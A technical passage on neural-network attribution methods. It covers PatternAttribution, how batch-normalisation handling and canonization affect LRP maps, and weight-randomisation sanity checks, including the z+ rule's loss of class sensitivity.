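PatternAttribution is a form of Deep Taylor that searches for a root point along the pattern. In the first example, the root point is (5, 3) − 2·(1, 0) = (3, 3), which is the distractor. If a neuron's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the weights, and PatternAttribution divides relevance in the same way as the w² rule.

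For each ReLU neuron, Kindermans and colleagues fit one pattern to the examples that activate it and another to the rest. The backward pass uses only the first pattern, because an inactive ReLU blocks the signal.

### What the patterns depend on

The argument holds only if an explanation should show where the signal is. A user who wants to know what the model's output depends on needs a different explanation, since setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 2 to 5. The pattern also depends on the data. If d tended to rise with s, and their covariance were half the variance of s, the same weights would get the pattern (1.5, 0.5). Two people who fit patterns for the same network on different data can therefore get different maps.

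Another problem in deeper networks is that PatternAttribution can lose relevance, because its shares don't depend on the current activations. Suppose the training set for the running example contains only (2, 1) and (1, 2), with outputs 5 and 9. The unit h₂ equals 3 for both inputs, so its covariance with the output is zero. The output neuron's pattern is (−¼, 0, ¼), and multiplying it by the weights gives shares of (¼, 0, ¾). At (2, 1), PatternAttribution assigns 1.25 to h₁, nothing to h₂ and 3.75 to h₃. But h₃ is inactive, so its ReLU blocks the 3.75. In realistic training data h₂ would vary, but relevance can still disappear in this way.

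Kindermans and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16 with a form of pixel flipping, replacing up to 100 patches of 9 × 9 pixels in each ImageNet validation image with their average colour. PatternAttribution with separate patterns for active neurons, the version adapted to ReLUs, reduced the classifier's confidence fastest, by a large margin. The simple covariance pattern did worse than scores based on the weights or on the whole input, even though it is exact for the linear example.

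### Fitted parameters in software

Fitting the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four GPUs. A library therefore needs a separate fitting step before the first explanation. Alber describes the one in iNNvestigate, which was run by calling `analyzer.fit(X_train)`. The patterns have the same shape as the weights, so the analyser must store about 138 million extra numbers for VGG-16.

It also has to match each pattern to its layer. Alber's code keeps the patterns in a list in forward order and takes one from the end whenever the backward pass reaches a layer with weights. In simplified form:

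```
def pattern_mapping(layer, inputs, outputs, arrived):
    a = patterns.pop()                # last pattern not yet used
    copy = layer with weights a, no activation
    if layer contains a ReLU:
        arrived = arrived where outputs > 0, otherwise 0
    return gradient(copy(inputs), inputs, start=arrived)
```

PatternAttribution changes only the copy's weights, from `a` to `W * a`. Alber implements it as a subclass that overrides one method.

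The list works if the backend visits every layer exactly once, in reverse order. A layer that the network uses twice would take two patterns, and every layer below it would then get the wrong one. A network with branches may have several valid reverse orders. A mismatch causes an error only if the shapes differ, and five of VGG-16's convolutions have weights of the same shape. Storing each pattern under its layer's name is safer.

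One test can catch most mistakes. For every neuron, the products of weights and pattern entries should add up to 1, because cov(Σ w_i·x_i, y) equals var(y). Patterns from another layer will almost certainly fail this test, as will patterns computed before further training changed the weights.

In *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!*, Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) say the iNNvestigate library contains the reference implementation of both pattern methods. Version 2.0.0 removed them "temporarily", along with DeepLIFT, and the next release deleted the leftover fitting code. They were still missing in version 2.1.2, so using the reference implementation requires a 1.x version and the older Keras it depends on.

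## Batch normalisation: one function, two decompositions

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the values passing through it and usually sits next to a convolution. When a trained network makes a prediction, the two layers together compute a single weighted sum, so a program can treat them as one part or two. In 2019, Alber listed this choice as an open research question because its effect on the attributions was unclear. A similar question arises for batch normalisation alone, which can be treated as one linear step or two.

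During training, the layer subtracts the mean of the current batch of examples from each value and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift k. After training, it uses a fixed mean m and variance σ²:

BN(u) = g·(u − m)/√(σ² + δ) + k = s·u + t,

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, s = g/√(σ² + δ) and t = k − s·m. After a convolution, all positions in a feature map share the same s and t.

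### Different maps for the same function

Take the input x = (2, 1) and a unit u = −2x₁ + x₂, followed by batch normalisation with s = −1 and t = 0. Nothing in training prevents a negative scale. Then u = −3 and v = −u = 3. As one part, the two steps compute v = 2x₁ − x₂. If v has a relevance of 3, the map depends on the split:

| Treatment | Relevance of u | Map for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| One part, z+ rule | none, since u disappears | (3, 0) |
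| Two parts, z+ rule for u, relevance passes from v to u unchanged | 3 | (0, 3) |
| Two parts, z+ rule for u, partial derivative from v to u | −3 | (0, −3) |
| Gradient × input, one part or two | not needed | (4, −1) |

In the merged part, x₁ contributes 4 and x₂ contributes −1, so the z+ rule gives everything to x₁. In the split version, the rule gives credit only to inputs that raised u. Only x₂ raised u, and this lowered v, so the second row gives all the credit to the input that lowered the output. Both maps add up to 3, so a conservation check would not detect the problem.

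The third row shows the result when the software has no rule for batch normalisation and falls back on the partial derivative, iNNvestigate's default mapping. Applying the z+ rule to the normalisation step would give the second row again, because the step's only contribution, (−1)·(−3) = 3, is positive. Code that implements the rule by clipping weights would replace the −1 with zero and then divide 3 by 0.

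### When the split makes no difference

Suppose a part f feeds into a part g. Splitting them makes no difference if the mapping for the merged part returns the same values as the mapping for g followed by the mapping for f. Gradients have this property because, by the chain rule, the derivative of g∘f is the product of the two derivatives.

For weighted sums without biases, let B be the weight matrix of the lower part and A that of the upper part. The merged part then has the weight matrix AB. A gradient pass multiplies by A and then by B, which is the same as multiplying by AB. The z+ rule uses the positive parts of the weights, and (AB)⁺ generally differs from A⁺B⁺. In the example, A = (−1) and B = (−2, 1), so (AB)⁺ = (2, 0) while A⁺B⁺ = (0, 0). Two negative weights in a row have a positive product, which the z+ rule takes into account only if it is applied to the merged part.

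If A only multiplies each value by a positive number, as in batch normalisation after a convolution when all the scales are positive, then (AB)⁺ equals AB⁺. The scale cancels out of every z+ share because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Passing relevance through the normalisation unchanged then gives the same map as merging the layers, provided the rule leaves biases out. The same holds for the γ and αβ rules. With this layer order, the two treatments can differ only because of negative scales and biases.

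The relevance given to biases also depends on whether the layer is treated as one step or two, which is Alber's question. Suppose a value of 3 enters a batch normalisation layer that subtracts a mean of 1, divides by 1 and adds a shift of 1. As one step, the layer returns its input, which receives all the relevance. As two steps, it computes 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 + 1 = 3. A z+ rule that counts positive biases as extra neurons gives a third of the relevance to the added 1, so the input receives two thirds.

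The ε rule has the composition property as ε approaches zero, because in that limit it passes relevance through a weighted sum by multiplying the factors c from the LRP section by the weights, as a gradient pass does. The property holds only if every part uses the rule and includes its bias in the denominator.

The unit h₂ = x₁ + x₂ from the running example shows why both conditions matter. Its relevance is 6 under the basic rule. If normalisation before the weighted sum subtracts 0.5 from each input, then a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 0.5. With a bias of 1, the unit h₂ = a₁ + a₂ + 1 still equals 3.

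| Treatment of h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part, basic rule | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two parts, basic rule in both, biases included | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two parts, biases included, subtraction bypassed | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Two parts, biases left out, subtraction bypassed | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

In the second row, the upper part sends 3 to a₁, 1 to a₂ and 2 to its bias. Since x₁ contributes 2 to a₁, whose value is 1.5, it receives 3·2/1.5 = 4, and the subtracted 0.5 receives −1. Similarly, x₂ receives 1·1/0.5 = 2. Bypassing the subtraction leaves the inputs with 3 and 1.

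The property fails if an intermediate value is exactly zero. Subtracting 1 from each input and raising the bias to 2 leaves h₂ unchanged but makes a₂ zero, so no relevance reaches x₂, however small ε is. Values near zero cause a milder version of this problem unless ε is tiny. Such values may be common after batch normalisation, which centres values before adding its learned shift.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives the same result here whether the layers are merged or kept separate, because both layers are linear and constants do not affect its multipliers.

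### Should the implementation matter?

The composition property compares different splits of one network. Implementation invariance is a stronger requirement, since it covers any two networks that compute the same function. The appendix of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* contains a pair that differ only in the position of a bias of −1:

- p(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- q(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

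Both outputs are zero when x₁ is below 1, and the formulas agree everywhere else. At (3, 1) both networks return 1. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for p and (2, −1) for q. The basic LRP rule without biases gives the same two maps. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP and DeepLIFT as methods that violate the axiom. This is too general for LRP, because if the basic rule includes the biases, it matches gradient × input and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

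The main argument for the axiom is that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so two training runs can end with different weights but the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes it as undesirable for attributions to differ in that case. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* adds that scores that violate the axiom could carry information about the architecture.

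*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) assumes implementation invariance in its own formulation but acknowledges that methods can depend on the implementation. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) describe propagation rules as a form of message passing that depends on the network's structure by design. They consider invariance desirable and cite a 2019 comparison in which Montavon obtained very different relevance scores for two implementations of the same function.

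This dependence can be useful to someone who wants to know how a network computes its output. The networks p and q have different hidden values, so a map that describes the computation may reasonably differ between them. Invariance is also a poor guide to quality. A rule that divides the output equally among all the inputs is invariant, while the z+ rule violates invariance despite its smoother maps.

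The argument for invariance is strong for batch normalisation. Merging it with a neighbouring convolution keeps every ReLU and every prediction the same, and programmers often do it just to make a network run faster. If the map changes as a result, the change reflects how the network is stored rather than its strategy. It is a modest requirement that such rewrites leave the map unchanged.

### Merging the layers

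A program can meet this requirement by always merging the layers before it applies any rules. Rewriting a network into a standard form that computes the same function is called canonization, and libraries such as Zennit, which implements LRP for PyTorch, can do it automatically. The new parameters depend on the order of the layers. For input i and output j of the weighted sum:

| Order | New weight | New bias |
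|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, then batch normalisation | s_j·w_ij | s_j·b_j + t_j |
| Batch normalisation, then weighted sum | s_i·w_ij | b_j + Σ_i w_ij·t_i |

The formulas apply to dense and convolutional layers. ResNet, EfficientNet and the versions of VGG with batch normalisation use the first order, which is easy to merge. In the second order, merging moves each input's constant t_i·w_ij into the bias, which can change the z+ shares even if all the scales are positive.

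Merging does not bring all models that implement the same function to a single form, although Pahde and colleagues call the result the canonical form of all such models. The networks p and q have no normalisation to merge, so canonization leaves both unchanged and their maps still differ.

Most convolutions pad their input with zeros so that the filter can reach the edges. When batch normalisation comes first, the network adds these zeros after the shift t, so the padding does not include the shift. A merged layer with a single bias per filter adds the full shift everywhere, so its output is wrong at the border.

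Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with a 3 × 3 input, a normalisation step that adds 1, a border of zeros, and a 2 × 2 filter of ones. The output is 4 × 4. The correct bias is 4 in the middle, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners, because the filter covers four, two or one input values there. A single bias of 4 would be wrong at 12 of the 16 positions. In the top-left corner, where the input is 1, the output would be 5 instead of 2. They instead compute a map of biases by passing an image filled with the constant t through the original convolution, but standard convolutional layers have no place to store such a map.

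In DenseNet, each block receives the outputs of all earlier blocks and applies batch normalisation, a ReLU and a convolution, in that order. The normalisation cannot merge with the earlier convolutions, because they also feed other blocks with their own normalisation. It cannot merge with the convolution that follows either, because the ReLU lies between them.

Pahde and colleagues therefore swap the normalisation and the ReLU. Batch normalisation returns zero at z = −t/s, so a new activation function can apply the cut-off there:

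- If s > 0, it returns x when x > z, and z otherwise.
- If s < 0, it returns x when x < z, and z otherwise.

Normalising the result gives the same value as the original order. For s = 2 and t = −2, the threshold z is 1. The threshold leaves an input of 3 unchanged, and normalisation maps it to 4. It raises an input of 0 to 1, which normalisation maps to 0. After the swap, the normalisation can be merged with the convolution. The published formula has −z in place of z when s is negative, which gives wrong values. With s = −1 and t = 3, for example, an input of 1 should become 2, but the printed formula returns 0.

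The swap changes an inactive unit's value from 0 to z, so the unit now contributes to the convolution. In the example with z = 1, an inactive unit with an original weight of 1 adds 2 to the next sum, and a bias of −2 cancels this. The z+ rule ignores negative biases, so LRP gives relevance to a unit that has no effect. Canonization makes the choice of decomposition consistent, but the standard form is not necessarily the best one for a given rule.

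Relation Networks answer questions about images. In the version that Pahde and colleagues use, the last normalisation layer of the image part precedes a dense layer that also takes coordinates and an encoded question as input. Of the dense layer's 180 inputs, 48 pass through the normalisation, so the program must change only the weights for those 48.

A simple test for all these rewrites is to compare the outputs of the original and canonized networks on several inputs. This would expose a wrong border, a wrong threshold or a misplaced weight before any attribution is computed.

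### An earlier kind of normalisation

The first evidence that the treatment of normalisation matters comes from local renormalisation, which some older image networks use. It divides each unit's value by an amount that grows with the values of its neighbours:

y_k = x_k / (1 + b·Σ_i x_i²)^c,

where b and c are constants. Since the divisor depends on the current input, no fixed weights can absorb it. The same problem affects layer normalisation in transformers.

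In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) compared two mappings for these layers. One passes relevance through unchanged. The other uses a Taylor expansion, which can also give relevance of the opposite sign to neighbours that suppressed the unit. They tested both by pixel flipping with random colours on 5,000 images from each of three datasets, and measured the area under the curve of the class score, where lower is better.

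On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the Taylor mapping reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the ε rule at ε = 0.01, and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the αβ rule at α = 2 and β = −1. On ImageNet, the result depended heavily on the rule used in the other layers. The Taylor mapping lowered the area by 35.84 with ε = 1, but raised it by 8.47 with ε = 100 and by 1.98 with the z+ rule. The ε rule gave similar results on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, where the mapping lowered the area by 33.13 with ε = 1 and raised it by 5.34 with ε = 100.

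### Merging compared with bypassing

In *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) tested merging on batch normalisation itself. Their baseline bypassed the layer, as the original Deep Taylor work did, and they also used that work's rules for the other layers.

The CIFAR-10 network had seven convolutions, each followed directly by batch normalisation, and reached 93.78% accuracy. Merging gave a stronger contrast between object and background in every example shown. Bypassing already gave good maps for objects on a plain background of a very different colour, but poor ones for a frog, a horse and a deer on more varied backgrounds. Merging improved those three maps, but they were still less clear than the maps for plain backgrounds.

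The two treatments gave nearly the same maps for a convolutional network trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The main difference was slightly less relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9.

A correct merge does not guarantee a useful map. Dense networks with batch normalisation classified at least 97% of the digits correctly, but under both treatments their maps highlighted the whole centre of the image and were unusable. A dense network without batch normalisation gave good maps. Guillemot and colleagues suspect that the fixed position of the MNIST digits is responsible, but they did not test this.

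They judged all these results by eye, and expected a good map to mark the outlines and important shapes of the object. The CIFAR-10 maps support merging only if the network relies on those shapes. They also suggested rewriting a convolution as a dense layer to handle normalisation with different parameters at each position, but did not test this.

### Measuring the effect of canonization

Pahde and colleagues replaced visual judgement with measurements. They took pretrained versions of VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121 and explained up to 640 ImageNet images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes, with and without canonization. They used three methods:

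- Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to the z+ rule.
- A composite with the z+ rule in the convolutions and the ε rule in the dense layers.
- A composite with the αβ rule at α = 2 and β = −1 in the convolutions and the ε rule in the dense layers.

They left out the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop on the grounds that canonization does not affect them. This is true when the program merges neighbouring linear layers, but the DenseNet swap does affect Guided Backprop if a scale is negative. The backward signal then reaches the activation function with the opposite sign, so clipping removes the values it previously kept.

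The table shows the results for the composite with the z+ and ε rules. Each cell gives the value without canonization and then with it:

| Measure | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Relevance inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
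| Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.19 |
| Similarity to another class's map (lower is better) | 0.57 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Faithfulness is the average drop in the class score during pixel flipping with blurred regions. For this composite, canonization moved relevance towards the object in all four networks, but it clearly improved faithfulness only in DenseNet.

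The effect on DenseNet was large for the other methods too. With Excitation Backprop, faithfulness rose from 0.15 to 0.31, the share of relevance inside the box rose from 0.53 to 0.73, and sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.17. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which have a simpler layer order, Excitation Backprop's faithfulness and localisation scores changed by at most 0.02.

Canonization did not always help. In EfficientNet-B0, it reduced the αβ composite's faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20 and its share of relevance inside the box from 0.79 to 0.73. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this composite is poorly suited to EfficientNets. The choice of parameters cannot fully explain the decline, because canonization also lowered Excitation Backprop's localisation score in this network from 0.79 to 0.72.

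The objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre, which makes localisation scores easier to inflate. Pahde and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on Pascal VOC 2012, where the images are more varied. There, canonization raised Excitation Backprop's localisation score in EfficientNet-B0 from 0.26 to 0.37, the reverse of the ImageNet result. It again made the αβ composite worse, lowering faithfulness from 0.18 to 0.11. Canonization therefore seems to harm the αβ composite consistently, while its effect on Excitation Backprop depends on the images.

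Canonization also tended to make the maps for different classes more alike. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to a stronger focus on the object, which maps of the same image would share. That is plausible, but the numbers would be the same if the maps had become less informative about the class. The rise in similarity from 0.39 to 0.48 in DenseNet is a disadvantage for a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

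The Relation Network answered questions about artificial scenes, where the objects relevant to each question are known. On complex questions, canonization raised the share of top-ranked pixels that fell on those objects from 0.54 to 0.63 for an LRP composite, but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.62 for Excitation Backprop. Faithfulness changed by no more than 0.01.

The size of these effects also depends on the baseline. The composites have rules only for convolutional and dense layers, so without canonization the result depends on how the software handles a normalisation layer. It could pass relevance on unchanged or multiply it by s, which gave (0, 3) and (0, −3) respectively in the example at the start. The experiments show that canonization often beats one such default, but not that it beats every way of treating the layers separately.

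In their last experiment, Pahde and colleagues searched for the best values of γ in VGG-13 with batch normalisation. They divided the layers into four groups and tried six values for each, with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 configurations. High values in the lowest layers did well on every measure, but the best value for faithfulness in those layers changed considerably with canonization. Parameters tuned on a network with separate normalisation layers may therefore need retuning after a merge, even though the network's predictions are the same.

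## Weight randomisation: testing what each mapping preserves

Randomising a network's weights destroys its function, so a map that explains the predictions should change, whereas the map should ideally stay the same after canonization, which keeps the function. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this change by replacing trained weights with random numbers, computing the map again and comparing it with the original.

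### Results of the test

Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down, one layer or block at a time, until all the network's weights are random. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained. Adebayo and colleagues applied both to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and to smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps using several measures, including Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. Both equal 1 for identical maps.

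The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while the Guided Backprop maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. In the gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks were randomised. The outline can come from the image itself, because both methods multiply by the input. The ranking of the absolute scores also stayed similar, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

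Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in this code had kept the Guided Backprop maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. The method does depend on the lower layers' weights, but it still failed the test at the top of the network, because randomising the last layer of VGG-16 left its map unchanged.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly but still marked most of each digit as positive, so a user could mistake them for reasonable explanations. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model.

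### Why Guided Backprop redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyses a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense output layer, with random weights centred on zero. Guided Backprop's map for this network is a weighted sum of filters. A filter contributes at a given position only if it is active there and has a positive weight into the output.

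A filter is active when its product with the image patch it covers is positive, so active filters point, on average, in the direction of the patch. The remaining output weights are all positive, so the filters add up to approximately the patch. Repeating this at every position redraws the image, whichever class the user chose.

A two-pixel example shows the effect. The patch is (2, 1), and eight filters of length 1 are spaced 45° apart, starting at (1, 0). Four of the filters are active, and their sum is (2.41, 1), which is nearly proportional to the patch. With many filters in each direction, the random positive output weights average out and leave this sum almost unchanged apart from its scale.

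The gradient keeps both positive and negative output weights, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Deconvnet removes the negative weights but includes inactive filters, which point the opposite way from the active ones, so its filters cancel too. Max-pooling mostly selects active filters, so adding it makes Deconvnet behave much like Guided Backprop.

This averaging takes relatively few filters when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat, while a random dense network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, the dense network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

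With trained weights, the map reconstructs only part of the image, because many trained filters respond to edges and other specific patterns, and patches without those patterns disappear. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. Once the convolutions had their trained weights, using trained rather than random dense layers made almost no difference to the map.

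They also made a hard-to-see change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG-16 to classify it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backprop map hardly changed. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more under the gradient than under Guided Backprop or Deconvnet.

Nie and colleagues' experiments show that Guided Backprop and Deconvnet maps contain very little information about how the dense layers choose between classes. They conclude that both methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This goes too far for a trained network, because the convolutions that select the visible patches also supply the classifier's features.

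### How the z+ rule loses the class

The z+ rule fails for a different reason, which Sixt and colleagues found in the matrices of shares that LRP multiplies together. The argument has four steps:

1. Each column of a layer's matrix Z holds the shares that one upper neuron passes down. Under z+, no share is negative and each column adds up to 1.
2. The map is the product Z₁Z₂…Z_n times the relevance at the top.
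3. Each column of Z₁Z₂ is a weighted average of the columns of Z₁. Averages lie between the vectors they combine, so the columns become more alike as the product grows. Sixt and colleagues picture them as a cone that narrows with every layer.
4. In the limit, all columns point in one direction c. The product is then a rank-1 matrix, cγᵀ, where γ is a fixed vector. For any top-layer relevance v, the map is cγᵀv, which is c times a single number.

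The chosen class affects only v, so it can change only that number. Software normally rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the number's size and leaves at most its sign.

As an example, suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix of shares, with columns (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and class B with all its relevance on the second. The table shows what reaches the neurons below:

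| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Cosine of the angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (0.506, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.506) | 0.9997 |

If the scores of A and B are 10 and −5, their maps after four layers are (5.06, 4.94) and (−2.47, −2.53). After rescaling, the maps differ mainly in sign. Sixt and colleagues saw such reversals when they randomised the last layer, so they also compared the original maps with inverted ones.

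The theorem describes an infinite product of matrices and excludes some cases, such as a limiting matrix with a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when the two neurons share no inputs. In 1 × 1 convolutions, neurons at different positions use different inputs, so the columns converge only within each position. Overlapping filters mix the positions gradually. The theorem therefore does not determine how far a real network with a finite number of layers converges.

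### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence to measure it. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards and computed the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. The last column of the table gives the cosine for the starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A cosine of 1 means the starting vector no longer affects the direction of the map.

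The test used 200 images and five random vectors per image. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly every modified backward rule tested reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which amounts to gradient × input in these networks. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network for CIFAR-10.

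Negative shares did not always prevent convergence, since the αβ rule still converged with α = 2 and β = −1. With α = 5 and β = −4, convergence was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50, and the maps were noisy. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but the theoretical explanation for this is incomplete because it relies on measurements of a single set of fitted patterns.

Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class and a random class in the same trained network. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical.

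DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. A negative contribution that passes back through a negative weight becomes positive. In the running example, x₂ lowers h₁ and h₁ lowers the output, so x₂ receives positive credit through h₁. The z+ rule drops this path. When Sixt and colleagues stopped the two kinds of contribution from mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that the mixing prevents convergence.

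### Composites and contrastive maps

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported that z+ maps barely changed with the class. Gu, Yang and Tresp used the bounded rule at the pixels and the z+ rule in the other layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The maps for the three most probable classes were almost identical to each other and to a single map for ten randomly chosen classes together.

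Gu and colleagues attribute the maps' insensitivity to class to the ReLUs and max-pooling, because the forward pass fixes which neurons can receive relevance, whatever the class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation because gradient maps change with the class, even though the gradient passes through the same ReLUs and pooling layers.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive LRP, computes a second map for the opposite of the class, for example by dividing the same score among all other classes. It subtracts this map from the first and keeps the positive values. In the example above, subtracting B's map from A's after three layers gives (0.037, −0.037), so the contrastive map is (0.037, 0). This map correctly favours the first input for class A, but it retains less than 4% of the original relevance, and each further layer cuts this to a third because the two classes' maps keep converging.

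LRP composites that use the basic rule in the dense layers work better in some networks. In VGG-16, their maps changed when Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights, although the relevance still converged in the convolutional layers.

The composite did not solve the problem in ResNet-50. This network has only one dense layer, which receives the average of a 7 × 7 grid. On such a small grid, a few 3 × 3 convolutions connect most positions, and the relevance converges across the whole image.

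Some applications may not need class-sensitive maps. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features can predict the disease and the image contains no competing evidence. But if a photograph shows a cat and a dog, a method that produces the same map for both classes cannot explain why the network chose one over the other.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the randomisation test because of the images chosen. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so maps from a trained network and a random one may both show that digit.

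They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ between networks. In one task, each image could contain a digit and an added shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, and Guided Backprop highlighted the one each network had learned to identify. In another task, two ImageNet pictures appeared side by side and only one determined the label. The trained network's map focused on that picture, while a random network's map covered both.

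These examples show that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned, and they fit Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutions determine which image patches remain in the map. They do not test whether the method distinguishes between classes within one network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but consider the randomisation test too weak to choose between methods.

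Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the similarity scores as a ranking. Several of them helped develop LRP, which scores poorly on the test. Their first argument concerns noise. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero and the method that produced them appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage.

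*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT and methods with unmodified gradients responded to randomisation. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Part of the measured change could then come from this noise.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the computation intact. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no upper layers can make it relevant. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a layer has equal numbers of large and small activations, and the large ones are at least ten times bigger. If the large activations' total contribution to a neuron with random weights is positive, the small ones have at most about a 3% chance of matching it. With 100 times as many small activations as large ones, the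 limit rises to 25%, so the argument depends on how common large activations are.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals because much of the signal bypassed that layer. An accurate map should also stay similar in this case.

Their occlusion tests, a form of pixel flipping, covered the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. The resulting ranking of methods differed from that of the randomisation test. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants did clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

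Both results can be right. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that highlights that object for every class can still mark the pixels that support the predicted class. An occlusion test on the predicted class does not show whether the map would change for another class.

Binder and colleagues make a strong case against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but they accept the test as a check of whether randomisation changes the maps at all. Their objections do not explain Sixt and colleagues' main results. The cosine measure uses neither SSIM nor random weights, and the comparison between classes leaves the trained network unchanged. Noise would make two maps differ, so it cannot explain why they are nearly identical.

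### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, look for a single explanation for both Guided Backprop and the z+ rule. They classify both as negative filtering rules, which remove terms from the gradient pass so that the result has a larger inner product with the layer's input.

In the running example, the input is (2, 1). Its inner product is 5 with the gradient, (1, 3), and 6 with the Guided Backprop map, (2, 2). The cosine of the angle between a map and the input, which Zheng and colleagues call alignment, is 0.71 for the gradient and 0.95 for Guided Backprop. Before the final multiplication by the input, the z+ rule gives (5/3, 5/3), which has the same alignment as (2, 2).

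Their theory requires random weights with no preferred direction, a weaker condition than the normal distribution Nie and colleagues assumed. In VGG-16, they replaced the gradient rule with a filtering rule one layer at a time, starting at the top. Alignment rose as they replaced more layers and was higher with random weights than with trained ones. Randomising the upper layers therefore does not disrupt the process that makes the map resemble the input.

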